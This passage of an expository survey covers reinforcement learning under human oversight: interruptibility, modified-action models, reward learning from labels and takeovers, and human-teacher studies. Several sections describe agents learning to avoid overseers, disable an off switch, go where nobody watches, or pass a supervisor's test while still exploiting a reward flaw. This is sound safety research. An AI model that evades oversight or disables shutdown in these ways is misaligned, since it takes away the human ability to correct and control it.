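In the lava grid, the program signals to the learner that the blocked move had a terrible result. In many overrides, the teacher substitutes another action without such a signal, and the learner receives whatever reward follows.

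Orseau and Armstrong (2016), in *Safely Interruptible Agents*, describe how overriding an agent's actions can distort learning even if the reward is correct. A warehouse robot earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for fetching a box from outside. When it rains, which is half the time, a person shuts the robot down outside and carries it in, so it earns nothing. Fetching therefore earns 0.5 on average, less than sorting, so the robot has a reason to stay indoors although its owner still wants the boxes from outside.

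"Safely Interruptible Agents" calls a learner safely interruptible if repeated interruptions don't stop it from learning to act as well as it would if nobody were ever going to interrupt it again. The paper's first step is to temporarily replace the learner's policy without changing its observations, so the record looks as if the learner had chosen the substituted action itself.

Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, turned this into a more general model, the modified-action Markov decision process. An ordinary Markov decision process consists of the states, actions, rewards and rules of movement that the learner faces. They add a function,

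P(a | π, s),

the probability that action a takes effect in state s when the learner's policy is π. Without overrides, this is just the probability that π gives to a. With overrides, the learner proposes one action and the environment may receive another. Because the function depends on the whole policy, it can also describe a supervisor who checks how the robot would behave elsewhere before letting it proceed. It covers a worn motor or a damaged wheel too, since these also change what the robot does.

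### What each learning rule passes back

Suppose the parcel robot starts at the entrance, one step before the junction. From the junction, the stairs are still worth 8.1 and the corridor 6.56, and the reward ignores dents. The teacher stands at the junction and changes nine out of ten left turns to right turns. The entrance also has a service door to a second staircase, where nobody is watching. That route delivers the parcel on the fifth action, so at the entrance it is worth 0.9⁴ × 10, also 6.56.

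After each step, the robot moves its estimate for the executed action towards the reward plus γ times the value of the next state. Three common rules differ only in how they value that next state:

- Q-learning uses the action with the highest estimate there.
- Virtual Sarsa draws an action from the robot's own policy and uses the estimate for that.
- Empirical Sarsa uses the estimate for the action that was executed there.

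When the robot proposes left and the teacher turns it right, all three rules correct the estimate for right. They correct the estimate for left only on the one occasion in ten when the turn goes through, and those trips show what the stairs pay. All three therefore arrive at 8.1 for left and 6.56 for right, and at the junction all three keep proposing left. They disagree about the entrance:

| Learning rule | Value of the junction | Value of going there from the entrance | Choice at the entrance |
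|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 8.1 | 7.29 | Junction |
| Virtual Sarsa | 8.1 | 7.29 | Junction |
| Empirical Sarsa | 6.71 | 6.04 | Service door |
| Direct reward maximisation | Not estimated | 6.04 | Service door |

Q-learning passes back the value of the best action, whether or not the teacher allows it. Virtual Sarsa passes back the value of the action the robot would propose, which is the same action. The override therefore doesn't affect the value learned at the entrance, so every time the robot walks up to the teacher and proposes left, and the teacher turns it right.

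Empirical Sarsa averages over the outcomes at the junction, which gives 0.9 × 6.56 + 0.1 × 8.1, or about 6.71. That makes the watched route worth less than the service door, so the robot learns to go where overrides are rarer. But if the teacher's corrections raise the reward, the same rule draws the robot towards the teacher, and it may come to depend on the teacher.

Direct reward maximisation tries out whole policies, measures the total reward of each and keeps the better ones, as evolution strategies do, without estimating the values of single actions. The measured total includes the effect of every override, including one at the current step. Suppose the service door is locked, and the teacher now ends the trip with no reward in nine out of ten cases where the robot proposes left. Proposing left is then worth 0.81 and proposing right 6.56, so a reward maximiser proposes right. Empirical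 Sarsa still proposes left, because it compares the values of the two turns when they are executed.

Langlois and Everitt distinguish two ways a learner can get around the teacher. It can steer towards situations with less oversight, or it can shape its policy to avoid triggering an override. A reward maximiser is the only method here that learns what the teacher wants at the junction, but it also has an incentive to do both. Empirical Sarsa has an incentive to do only the first, and the other two rules have no incentive to do either. The second has happened in practice, in Saunders and colleagues' Atari study with a human overseer, where a learner came to defeat a trained blocking program.

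Langlois and Everitt derive these incentives from causal diagrams. In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) redrew the diagram for overrides because one of its arrows could suggest that the learner sees the override before choosing. They also warn that such diagrams are reliable only if the other parts of the system don't adapt to one another. A person who changes how they block the robot as its habits change could well violate that condition. Langlois and Everitt prove their results for Q-learning and Sarsa from the update rules, so those results don't depend on the diagrams.

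### The catch in the proofs

Orseau and Armstrong proved in 2016 that Q-learning is safely interruptible and ordinary Sarsa is not. They also proposed a repaired version, "Safe Sarsa", which Langlois and Everitt's virtual Sarsa generalises. All these proofs require that every action take effect repeatedly in every state, including the actions the teacher wants to prevent. If the teacher blocks every left turn, the robot never corrects its initial estimate of the value of turning left, so it proposes left forever if that estimate was high and never if it was low.

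Orseau and Armstrong deal with this by having the system ignore some presses of the stop button. Under one schedule that they prove sufficient, the system obeys a press at step t with probability 1 − 1/log t, so after a million steps it would still ignore about 7% of presses. A smaller constant in the formula lowers this share, but the system then learns about the blocked actions more slowly. Ignoring some presses may be acceptable when the button is used to bring a robot in from the rain, but hardly when it is used to keep one from falling down a staircase.

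The blocking scheme of Abel and colleagues avoids the problem, since the robot receives an invented result for left and never has to take the stairs. But the scheme attaches this result to the proposed action, so every learning rule uses it. If the teacher blocks all left turns this way, even Q-learning values the junction at only 6.56. Going there from the entrance is then worth 5.90, and the robot takes the service door. Q-learning ignores overrides only if the software records the executed action. The guarantee about blocking assumes that the teacher watches every door.

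### Three test environments

Langlois and Everitt tested the four methods in one environment of their own and two adapted from *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017).

In their own environment, the learner chooses between a simulated task and a real one, and the reward has a flaw that it can exploit in both. Before the learner acts on the real task, a supervisor tests its policy in simulation. If the test reveals exploitation, the supervisor makes the learner abort, which gives a reward of −3. Each method reached the same policy in all 100 of its training runs. Q-learning and virtual Sarsa chose the real task and openly tried to exploit the flaw, so the supervisor made them abort every time. They earned close to −3 per episode, although doing the real task properly would have earned almost 2. Empirical Sarsa chose the simulated task, where nobody intervenes, and earned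 about 1. The direct reward maximiser learned to pass the supervisor's test and still exploit the flaw.

Langlois and Everitt argue that Q-learning and virtual Sarsa may be preferable despite their low scores, because they make the flaw in the reward obvious. This makes auditing easier, since an inspector can use the log of refused attempts to find where the reward and the teacher disagree.

The second environment is the off-switch gridworld. The shortest way to the goal, which gives a reward of 50, leads through a cell that stops the learner with 50% probability. A stopped learner stays in place and loses 1 per step until the episode ends, after at most 100 steps. The learner can take a longer path to press a button that disables the interruption. Q-learning and virtual Sarsa did not press the button, while empirical Sarsa and the reward maximiser did. The published training curves average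 15 runs per method, while the appendix gives the number as 10 and reports that each method ended with the same behaviour in every run. But some virtual Sarsa runs switched back and forth during training, probably because the learning rate was fixed. Researchers still use this test, and *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) includes it in a set of tests for agents built on language models.

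### The cost of ignoring overrides

In the third environment, with the same numbers of runs, ignoring overrides was a mistake. A flask of whisky stands on the way to a gold coin. The coin gives a reward of 50 and the whisky gives 5, but after drinking it the learner acts at random 90% of the time and takes much longer to reach the coin. Q-learning and virtual Sarsa drank the whisky, while the two methods that had disabled the off switch walked around it.

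The reason is the same as at the junction. After the whisky, Q-learning still values each state by the best action, which is to walk straight to the coin. It ignores how rarely the agent will manage to carry out that action, so it treats the whisky as a reward of 5 with no drawback. These rules treat a stop button and a damaged motor the same way, since both replace the proposed action with another. A robot that ignores its teacher's overrides will therefore also ignore damage to its own wheels, and will go down the stairs again even with a bent axle.

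A designer can partly separate teacher interventions from motor failures by choosing which action to record. If the software records the executed action when the teacher intervenes and the proposed action when the motor fails, Q-learning ignores the interventions and learns to avoid the failures. This works only if the software can detect which of the two happened, and if the failure depends on the state and the proposed action, not on the rest of the policy.

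Ignoring overrides can be a mistake even when they come from a person. Orseau and Armstrong mention a robot that its owner switches off every night at 2 a.m. The owner would want it to finish or put down its load first, but a learner that acts as if nobody will interrupt it has no reason to do either. In *Virtuously Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Åslund, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2018) add an adversary who can put the learner in danger. They prove that the designer must then trade the chance that the learner ends up with the best policy against the chance that it escapes the danger.

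### Deep learning and policy gradients

The convergence proofs cover learners that keep a separate estimate for every state and action. Larger systems use neural networks, and small design choices can change how they respond to overrides. Leike and colleagues trained Rainbow, a deep version of Q-learning that normally adds up the rewards of several steps before using its estimates. They cut this to one step because with three the learner quickly learned to avoid the whisky. The intermediate rewards depend on the actions that took effect, so they include some information that one-step Q-learning leaves out. Lengthening the sum to speed up training may therefore also teach an agent to avoid being overridden.

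Much less is known about policy-gradient methods, such as PPO, which are now used to train many robots and language models. These methods adjust the policy directly, making actions more likely if they led to more reward than expected. Leike and colleagues write that policy gradient is not safely interruptible, but Orseau and Armstrong, whom they cite, proved this only for Sarsa and left the question open for methods that search over policies.

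Langlois and Everitt ran one test of REINFORCE, the simplest policy-gradient method. The learner chooses among three actions with rewards of 1, 0 and −1, and an override tends to choose the actions that the learner's policy makes least likely. Over 100 runs, the direct reward maximiser learned to put most of its probability on the worst action and averaged a reward of 0.55. Q-learning and both forms of Sarsa always proposed the best action and averaged −0.46. REINFORCE split its probability between the best and the middle action and averaged −0.54, the lowest of all. Langlois and Everitt say that REINFORCE can be shown to behave differently from the other methods, but they leave an exact account to future work.

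With more ordinary overrides, the answer again depends on what the software records. A policy-gradient update assumes that the recorded action came from the policy. *Safety Filtering While Training* (2024) therefore requires methods that learn only from their current policy to store the proposed action. The override then becomes part of the environment, where "left" leads into the corridor nine times in ten. The update pushes the policy towards more reward with the overrides included, so the policy should favour the service door at the entrance, much as direct reward maximisation does. The paper also warns that the learner may depend on the safety filter, a program that replaces unsafe actions, and perform badly without it.

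Storing the proposed action also causes a problem when the filter turns many proposals into the same action. If a filter limits the robot's left turns to 20 degrees, proposals of 30 and 80 degrees both become 20, and the robot can't tell from the outcome which was closer to acceptable. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (2025) calls this action aliasing. It finds aliasing more harmful when the designer builds the filter into the policy than when the designer treats it as part of the environment.

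Even in the environment, aliasing can stop learning. *Koopman Control Barrier Filters in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes runs in which the filter removes most of the differences between actions early, so the learner has no basis for improving. A penalty that grows with the distance between the proposed action and the nearest allowed action restores the missing information. With this penalty, no runs stalled in a simulated pole-balancing task when the learner estimated the values of proposed actions, and 1 in 10 stalled when it used executed actions.

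The penalty also gives the learner a reason to avoid overrides, as does the −1 that Luo and colleagues attach to each takeover. If a filter checks every action in every state, the learner can avoid overrides only by proposing acceptable actions. A human overseer has blind spots, so the learner could also avoid overrides by taking unacceptable actions that the person misses.

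## Experiments with simulated teachers

Proofs about guidance rely on assumptions about the teacher, and researchers can write a program that teaches according to the same assumptions. This simulated teacher usually has access to the true reward, or to a policy trained on it, and makes mistakes at a rate the researcher chooses. It can also give the same quality of guidance to hundreds of learners. Researchers can therefore worsen the guidance by a known amount and measure how much the learner's performance drops, which is rarely possible with human teachers.

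### Labels as advice

In 2013, Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues, in *Policy Shaping*, introduced a rule called Advise for learning from right/wrong labels without turning them into rewards. For each action a in a state, the learner takes the number of "right" labels minus the number of "wrong" ones, written Δ(a). If exactly one action is best, and each label is correct with probability C, then the probability that a is the best action is proportional to

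C^Δ(a) × (1 − C)^(sum of Δ over the other actions).

Suppose the parcel robot has a net count of 2 for turning right at the junction and 0 for turning left, and C is 0.8. Right gets 0.8² × 0.2⁰ = 0.64 and left gets 0.8⁰ × 0.2² = 0.04. Based on the labels, the probability for right is therefore 0.64/0.68, or about 0.94.

The robot also has evidence from its own trips. Griffith and colleagues used Bayesian Q-learning, which stores a probability distribution for each action value instead of a single estimate. The learner draws from these distributions many times and counts how often each action has the highest value. Suppose the resulting probabilities are 0.3 for right and 0.7 for left. Advise multiplies the two sets of probabilities, giving 0.3 × 0.94 = 0.282 for right and 0.7 × 0.06 = 0.042 for left. After rescaling, the robot turns right with probability 0.87.

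C determines how much a label counts. At C = 0.55, the same labels give right a probability of only 0.60, and the combined probability is 0.39, so the robot is still more likely to go left. A net count of 20 would raise the probability from the labels to 0.98, but a teacher who is correct 55% of the time needs to give about 200 labels to reach that count.

Multiplying the probabilities makes sense only if the action the teacher prefers also earns the most reward. At this junction it doesn't, because the reward doesn't account for dents. With enough deliveries by the stairs, the robot's own probability for left approaches 1, and if the teacher has stopped labelling by then, the robot goes back to taking the stairs.

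### Advice against reward

Griffith and colleagues compared Advise with three methods that convert each label into a number, +r or −r. Reward shaping adds the number to the reward, so the learner passes it back to earlier states. Action biasing adds it to the action's value only when the learner is choosing an action. Control sharing uses the labels to choose the action some of the time and otherwise leaves the choice to the learner. In all three, the labels' influence grows with each new one and otherwise fades at a fixed rate.

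The tests used small versions of two arcade games, Pac-Man on a 5 × 5 grid with one ghost and Frogger on a 4 × 4 grid with two cars. A win was worth 500 points and a loss −500. A person listed the best action in every state beforehand, and a program gave labels from that list. Where several actions were equally good, the researchers lowered the reward for all but one, so Advise's assumption of a single best action held.

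Each score below is the gain over the same learner without a teacher, as a share of the maximum possible reward. Scores are averaged over 500 runs of 300 games each.

| Labels | Game | Advise | Action biasing | Reward shaping | Control sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every action, all correct | Pac-Man | 0.77 | 0.58 | 0.54 | 0.34 |
| | Frogger | 0.45 | 0.16 | 0.11 | 0.07 |
| Every action, 55% correct | Pac-Man | −0.01 | −0.33 | −0.47 | −2.87 |
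| | Frogger | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.00 | −0.32 |
| 10% of actions, all correct | Pac-Man | 0.21 | 0.16 | 0.14 | 0.01 |
| | Frogger | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| 50% of actions, 80% correct | Pac-Man | 0.13 | 0.25 | 0.17 | −0.18 |
| | Frogger | 0.22 | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.01 |

Advise came first in six of the eight cases. Its clearest loss was in Pac-Man with half the actions labelled and 80% of the labels correct, where action biasing gained almost twice as much. Griffith and colleagues think action biasing gave the labels too much influence, but that with labels this frequent, the extra influence helped steer the agent towards the goal. Action biasing also led in Frogger with 55% correct labels, but by less than the spread between runs.

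The comparison wasn't quite fair, because Advise received the true value of C while its rivals kept the settings that worked best with perfect labels. In a follow-up test in Pac-Man, action biasing with r = 1,000 beat the unguided learner when 80% of labels were correct but fell far below it when 55% were. With the poorer labels, the best of the tested settings was r = 0, which ignores the teacher. A designer who knew the labels were nearly random could therefore have made action biasing do as well as Advise, which gained nothing from them either. Advise has the advantage of making this adjustment automatically, given C.

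C also doesn't need retuning when the task grows. On a 6 × 6 Frogger grid with 33,360 states, Advise still learned faster than the unguided learner, while the other three methods had almost no effect with their old settings.

In practice nobody knows C exactly. With a true C of 0.8, Griffith and colleagues tried estimates of 0.55, 0.8 and 1. The lowest gave the labels so little weight that the learner did about as well as without them. Surprisingly, an estimate of 1, which assumes perfect labels, sped up learning in both games, even though a single surplus label then makes the learner certain about an action, whether or not the label is right. The teacher labelled half of all actions in a small world, so later labels probably corrected most mistakes. They warn that the same overestimate can lead to a worse policy when labels are rare.

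Advise keeps a count for every state and action, so in a state that nobody has labelled it has nothing to offer. Wei, Kessler Faulkner and Thomaz (2021), in *Extending Policy Shaping to Continuous State Spaces (Student Abstract)*, replaced the counts with a neural network that estimates the probability y that an action is best. The network then expects a "right" label with probability

yC + (1 − y)(1 − C).

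Even when y is 1, the network gives a "wrong" label a probability of 1 − C, so one contradictory label can't cause a drastic change.

Wei and colleagues tested this on a simulated two-jointed arm reaching for a target. They averaged over 100 randomly drawn settings instead of tuning, because tuning with real people would use a lot of human feedback. They compared their method with DQN-TAMER, which combines predicted human feedback with the learner's own value estimates, but gave the true C only to their own method. With perfect labels, the new method collected 16% more reward over training than the unguided learner, and DQN-TAMER collected 5% more. At 75% correct, the gains shrank to 4% and 1%, neither statistically significant. At 60% correct, the new method collected 2% less than the unguided learner, again not a significant difference, and DQN-TAMER collected 6% less, which was significant.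 On this task, right/wrong labels probably stop helping when their accuracy falls to somewhere between 75% and 60%.

### Six kinds of feedback as reward models

In *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025) trained reward models on six kinds of feedback and then trained new learners with only those models as reward. The simulated teacher used the true reward to compare pairs of recorded segments, each up to 50 steps long, and to rate segments on a scale of 1 to 10. For demonstrations and corrections, it put a trained expert into the first state of a segment and recorded what the expert did. A correction pairs this recording with the original, worse segment, while a demonstration consists of the recording alone.

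The last two kinds concern groups of similar states and actions. A description gives the average reward of a group, and a descriptive preference ranks two groups. Metz and colleagues used 10,000 segments or groups in each of ten environments: six in which a simulated body had to move forward, one robot-arm task and three driving tasks.

Descriptions and descriptive preferences generally did best, but demonstrations did best for a simulated swimmer. In three environments, some of the learners trained on feedback matched the expert. For the swimmer and a four-legged "ant", they ended well below learners trained on the true reward. Comparisons, the usual choice for training language models, had no general advantage. The good results for descriptions are of limited practical use, because each description gives the learner the true average reward of a small region, and Metz and colleagues acknowledge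 that collecting such feedback from people would be difficult.

They also reduced the number of segments. Performance fell with every kind of feedback, but less with comparisons than with ratings and descriptions, where the drop was noticeable. The reduced sets kept the rating scale and the grouping computed from the full data, so the test may not show how well ratings and descriptions would work if a teacher had given only a few.

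#### Noisy feedback

Earlier researchers often simulated imperfect preferences by reversing a fixed share of them. Metz and colleagues mention a well-known 2017 experiment that assumed 10% of comparisons were wrong. A teacher simulated this way errs as often on obvious comparisons as on close ones. Metz and colleagues instead added random noise to the rewards that determined the comparisons, so most reversals affected segments of similar quality. They admit that this may underestimate human error, since a person can also click the wrong button when the difference is obvious.

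As the noise increased, the reward models trained on ratings and comparisons lost the most accuracy, measured as correlation with the true reward on recorded segments. Those trained on descriptions were more stable. The learners were often surprisingly robust. Moderate noise sometimes improved their final performance, particularly with corrections, perhaps because it kept the reward model from putting too much weight on tiny differences. The swimmer was more sensitive to noise than most of the other bodies.

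The noise is hard to compare across kinds of feedback. For demonstrations, the program slightly altered the recorded states and actions without running the task again. The altered recordings therefore don't include what happens when a real teacher steers badly, ends up somewhere else and has to recover.

#### Accurate rewards and good behaviour

A more accurate reward model did not reliably produce a better learner. For the ant, the learned rewards correlated highly with the true reward, but the learners did poorly. For a simulated humanoid, the correlation was lower, particularly with demonstrations, yet some learners performed almost as well as the expert.

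One explanation is that potential-based shaping changes a reward's values but not the best policy, so low correlation need not matter. High correlation can also mislead, because researchers measure it on recorded segments, and a learner in training soon produces behaviour that isn't in the recordings. Metz and colleagues note that their reward models are well defined only near the data. A designer who checks a reward model against held-out judgements therefore still has to train a learner on it and observe the result.

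Averaging all six reward models didn't reliably help either. The average matched the best single model for a simulated running cheetah but was no better than a typical single model for a two-legged walker. In preliminary tests, leaving out the weakest model, the one for corrections, worked better than including all six.

### Which kind of feedback tells the learner most

A robot that can choose what to ask for should consider how careful its teacher is. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, studied this with the noisy-rational choice model, in which a teacher with a higher β picks the better option more reliably. The learner started with 1,000 candidate rewards for a small grid world and could ask for a demonstration, a comparison or a decision about when to stop the robot. Demonstrations were the most informative when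 β was high and comparisons were the most informative when it was low, even though the teacher had the same β for both types of feedback.

A comparison can convey at most one bit of information because it has only two possible answers, while a choice among ten routes can convey up to 3.3 bits. But a careless teacher picks almost at random, and most of the ten routes may provide no information about what the robot is trying to learn.

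Suppose the robot must learn whether dents matter. The stairs are worth 2 if dents don't matter and −1 if they do, and nine other routes are worth 1 either way. With β = 0.1, the teacher demonstrates the stairs 10.9% of the time if dents don't matter and 8.3% if they do. When comparing the stairs with one other route, the same teacher picks the stairs 52.5% of the time if dents don't matter and 45.0% if they do. Neither answer reveals much, but the comparison gives about three times as much information as the demonstration.

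Jeon and colleagues' simulations suggested that a robot should ask for demonstrations first and comparisons later. Ghosal and colleagues show that the best order depends on the teacher, and that a robot with the wrong value of β may ask for the wrong kind of feedback from the start.

#### Overestimating the teacher

Designers often set β to 1 without measuring it. Ghosal and colleagues found that setting it too high does much more harm than setting it too low. In their proof, if the teacher makes a mistake, the probability the model gives the mistaken answer under the true reward falls exponentially as the assumed β rises. If the teacher makes no mistakes, the true reward remains among the best explanations whatever β the designer assumes.

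For example, suppose a teacher with β = 1 compares two routes five times, and the routes' values differ by 1. Each answer has a 27% chance of being wrong, so the majority is wrong in about one in eight such sets of five. If three answers are wrong and two are right, a robot that assumes β = 1 gives odds of 2.7 to 1 in favour of the wrong route, while one that assumes β = 10 gives odds of 22,000 to 1. A robot that assumes β = 0.1 stays almost undecided and can still easily switch to the other route.

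This seems to contradict the finding that Advise learned faster when it overestimated C. The results probably differ because the learners received different amounts of feedback. Griffith and colleagues' teacher kept labelling the same few states, so its mistakes could cancel out, while Ghosal and colleagues allowed only five answers. When feedback is scarce, as it usually is with human teachers, a low estimate is safer.

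Ghosal and colleagues also simulated teachers with systematic biases that no value of β describes exactly. Some teachers were short-sighted, some judged a route mostly by its most intense moment, and some were optimistic, overestimating the chance of good outcomes. Fitting β to each teacher's behaviour helped with the first two biases but not with optimism. Even where it helped, a learner that knew the exact bias often did much better.

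#### Seven people

To test whether the fitting works for real errors, Ghosal and colleagues recruited seven people. Each gave five demonstrations and five comparisons for each of five known rewards. The researchers added slippery controls to make the demonstrations difficult. They then fitted β on four of the rewards and used it to infer the fifth.

Fitting β improved the rewards inferred from demonstrations and did not worsen those inferred from comparisons, which people answered almost perfectly. It helped particularly when the learner could choose between the two. The study is good evidence for measuring β separately for each kind of feedback, but with seven participants and handicapped controls, it is not good evidence for ranking demonstrations below comparisons. Fitting also took 20 answers of each kind to interpret the next five, and Ghosal and colleagues did not include the time or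 mental effort of answering in their comparison.

### Learning from when the teacher takes over

A teacher may notice bad behaviour without being able to do much better. RLIF, a method from Luo and colleagues, gives a reward of −1 for the action just before the teacher takes over, so it can still learn from when such a teacher takes over. DAgger and its relatives instead copy the teacher's poor actions.

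Luo and colleagues built a simulated teacher from a policy that chose its actions and a separate estimate of action values that determined when it intervened. If the teacher's action was clearly better than the learner's by that estimate, the teacher took over with a probability of about 95%, and otherwise with about 5%. This let the researchers combine a poor policy with good value estimates. The three simulated tasks were turning a pen with a robotic hand, moving a two-legged body forward, and moving a one-legged body forward. The results below are success rates for the pen task and scores relative to a reference expert, set at 100, for the other two. HG-DAgger is a version of DAgger in which a person decides when to take over.

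| Task | Teacher's own level | RLIF | HG-DAgger | DAgger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pen | About 90 | 88 | 73 | 78 |
| | About 40 | 81 | 60 | 36 |
| | About 10 | 64 | 29 | 9 |
| Two-legged walker | About 110 | 109 | 54 | 58 |
| | About 70 | 100 | 45 | 20 |
| | About 20 | 103 | 12 | 12 |
| One-legged hopper | About 110 | 109 | 80 | 71 |
| | About 40 | 108 | 41 | 39 |
| | About 15 | 108 | 25 | 20 |

The copying methods did worse when the teacher was worse, while RLIF barely changed on the two walking tasks. RLIF led in every case except one, in which HG-DAgger learned from the best walking teacher and scored 113, with takeovers that came at random times and covered 85% of the steps.

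RLIF depends on the judge instead, so it gains little from a teacher who can neither do the task well nor recognise when it is done badly. With the weakest walking teacher, RLIF scored 103 when the judge came from a 110-level policy, 67 with a 60-level judge and 34 with a 10-level one.

Before training, the learner also received 50 recordings from a good expert for the pen and the hopper, and 10 for the walker. All of them carried a reward of 0, the best possible under this scheme. The takeovers alone give the learner little reason to improve on the teacher's action in a given state, because the teacher rarely intervenes once the learner's action is about as good. The recordings therefore probably explain part of why the learner scored 108 when its teacher scored 15. In the hopper task, RLIF scored between 75 and 104 even with takeovers at random times, which carry no information about mistakes.

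Luo and colleagues also tried RLIF with a person supervising a real robot arm, starting from five imperfect recordings. After six rounds and about 20 minutes, the arm inserted a peg in all 20 test trials. After seven rounds, it unfolded a cloth in 95% of trials.

### Letting the learner ask for help

In HG-DAgger and RLIF, the teacher has to watch all the time. *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism* (Cai, Peng and Zhou, 2025) introduced AIM, in which the learner asks the teacher to take over. AIM trains a function to output −1 for the teacher's actions and +1 for learner actions that differ too much from them. It also passes these values back to earlier states, so the learner can ask for help before it gets into trouble. The learner asks when the output is in the top 5% for its recent experience, and takes back control once its action is close enough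 to the teacher's.

Cai and colleagues compared methods in a driving simulator with a budget of 2,000 teacher-monitored steps. AIM reached its destination in 82% of test drives, against 61% for HG-DAgger and 84% for the teacher itself. Thrifty-DAgger, an older method in which the learner asks for help when it is uncertain or at risk, reached 58%.

The budget doesn't include all of the learner's driving, however. AIM's learner drove about 7,700 steps, while HG-DAgger's stopped at 2,000 because the teacher was watching each one. AIM therefore trades teacher time for more driving, most of it unsupervised. This is easy in a simulator, but on a road somebody would have to watch those steps too. The teacher was also a trained network, which can take over at once without having followed the drive. Cai and colleagues assume that the teacher always acts correctly, and they did not test the method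 with real people.

### Simulated and real takeovers

A simulated teacher that judges one action at a time may be a poor model of how people intervene. In *Q-OIL*, Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026) recorded eight people supervising a simulated robot arm on three tasks, for about 200,000 steps in all. People tended to take over when the robot had made little progress over the preceding steps, even though its current action was about as good as at other times.

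The takeovers were often clumsy. The average takeover action left the robot with more than three times as many steps left to finish as the best action would have, while the average action in a recorded demonstration left it with about twice as many. In 30% of takeovers, the robot ended up further from the goal than when it started.

Teegavarapu and colleagues then built a simulated teacher that usually takes over when the estimated value of the robot's situation has stopped rising. On held-out data, it identified 61% of the steps where people took over, compared with 45% for a teacher that judges single actions. But only 18% of its predicted takeovers were real, compared with 11% for the other teacher, so it is still a rough model.

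The choice of simulated teacher also changed which learning method looked best. A teacher that judged single actions favoured HG-DAgger, and one that took over at random improved the results of HIL, a method that adds takeovers to the learner's stored experience. When four people supervised six methods on two tasks, the full ranking of the methods matched only the one from the progress-based teacher. An exact match across six methods is unlikely to be luck, but the test involved only four people and two tasks.

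In those trials with people, RLIF failed to learn within the 8,000 or 12,000 steps allowed, although it had done well with Luo and colleagues' simulated teacher and their robot operator. One likely reason is that if people wait until the robot is stuck, the −1 falls on the last of many fruitless steps, while the mistake that caused the trouble may have come much earlier.

Teegavarapu and colleagues' method, Q-OIL, gives the robot a bonus for the teacher's actions during a takeover, in addition to the reward for finishing the task. The bonus could teach the robot to get into trouble so that someone will take over. At the junction, where left is worth 8.1 and right 6.56, a bonus of 2 for a takeover to the right raises the value of that turn to 8.56. If the robot used this higher value to update the move before it, the value of going to the junction from the entrance would rise from 7.29 to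 7.70. Q-OIL therefore keeps a second estimate without bonuses and uses only that estimate to value the next state. The robot then prefers right at the junction but has no extra reason to go there.

With larger bonuses, a version with only one estimate did worse. The full method ranked first with both the progress-based teacher and the four people.

### Repeated mistakes and human time

In the experiments with noisy labels and ratings, the program draws each error independently, whereas people tend to repeat their mistakes. If a teacher who is right 80% of the time always mistakenly approves of the stairs, then after five such labels Advise with C = 0.8 puts the odds in favour of the stairs at 4⁵, or 1,024 to 1, and each further approval multiplies them by four. Ghosal and colleagues simulate biased teachers, which come closer to repeating mistakes as people do.

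Simulated teachers also require no human labelling time. Griffith and colleagues' larger Frogger test ran for 50,000 games with half the actions labelled. If a game took ten actions and a person needed one second per label, labelling a single run would take about 69 hours.

If a comparison takes 5 seconds and a demonstration takes 30, then 10,000 comparisons take about 14 hours and 10,000 demonstrations take about 83 hours. A teacher could give six comparisons in the time one demonstration takes, so fixing the teacher's total time might well change which kind of feedback performs better.

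## Experiments with human teachers

Human teachers get tired, respond late and use buttons in ways the designers didn't intend. Experiments with people measure these habits, which simulated teachers usually lack. Most of the experiments involve fewer than 50 people, often students or the researchers themselves, so they provide better evidence about common habits than about which channel works best.

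### What people mean by a reward

Thomaz and Breazeal reported in *Teachable Robots* (2008) that people given a button for scoring past actions also use it to steer future ones, rewarding the learner in advance for something they hope it will do. Cederborg, Grover and colleagues, in *Policy Shaping With Human Teachers*, add that people also press such a button to encourage the learner, and that they did this less when given a separate button for encouragement. Najar and Chetouani define guidance as information about future actions and feedback as information about past ones. When the teacher has only one button, the learner can't tell the two apart. If the teacher presses "good" because the parcel robot is about to reach the corridor, the robot treats the press as a reward for its last action.

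People also tend to stop praising a learner once it seems to have mastered the task. This is a problem if the learner treats praise as reward. At the junction, praise of 2 raises the value of turning right from 6.56 to 8.56, above the 8.1 for the stairs. When the praise stops, the value drops back to 6.56 and the robot returns to the stairs.

Knox and Stone's TAMER, introduced in 2009, trains a function to predict the teacher's feedback and chooses the action with the highest prediction. This removes the incentive to collect praise in loops, but it assumes that an action earns much the same feedback however well the learner is doing. MacGlashan and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, found this assumption to be false. Whether people praised or criticised a decision depended partly on the learner's current behaviour. Their method, COACH, therefore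 treats feedback as an estimate of the advantage,

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s),

which is how much better an action is than what the learner usually does in that state. Suppose the teacher values the right turn at 10 and the stairs at 0. If the robot turns right one time in five, V is 2 and a right turn deserves +8. If it turns right nine times in ten, V is 9 and the same turn deserves only +1. Once it always turns right, the turn deserves 0, and feedback of 0 leaves the policy as it is. A teacher whose praise fades is then being consistent, and the robot keeps what it has learned.

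### Judging recorded games

Griffith and colleagues had tested policy shaping, which treats labels as evidence about the best action, only with a program as the teacher. In 2015, Cederborg and colleagues asked 26 volunteers to judge recorded games of Pac-Man. The game paused after each move, and the volunteers pressed one key for "correct" or another for "bad". Everyone judged the same moves so that the researchers could compare the labels fairly. Learners then played 1,000 games with each set of labels, with C, the assumed share of correct labels, set to 0.7.

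For an action with Δ more "correct" than "bad" labels, this version of policy shaping estimates the probability that the action is good as

C^Δ / (C^Δ + (1 − C)^Δ).

Each action gets its own estimate, so several can be good at once. An unlabelled action has a probability of 0.5. Two "correct" labels raise it to 0.84 and two "bad" labels lower it to 0.16. The learner multiplies these numbers by the probabilities from its own experience, so praise can at most double an action's weight compared with an unlabelled one, while criticism can push it close to zero.

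The volunteers competed with a program that had one winning policy and labelled every departure from it as bad. The scores below are averages over the 1,000 games.

| Source of labels | First test board | Second test board |
|---|---|---|
| None | 426 | 354 |
| Program | 444 | 372 |
| People, told nothing about silence | 462 | 413 |
| People, told that silence means approval | 447 | 371 |
| People, told that silence means disapproval | 459 | 410 |

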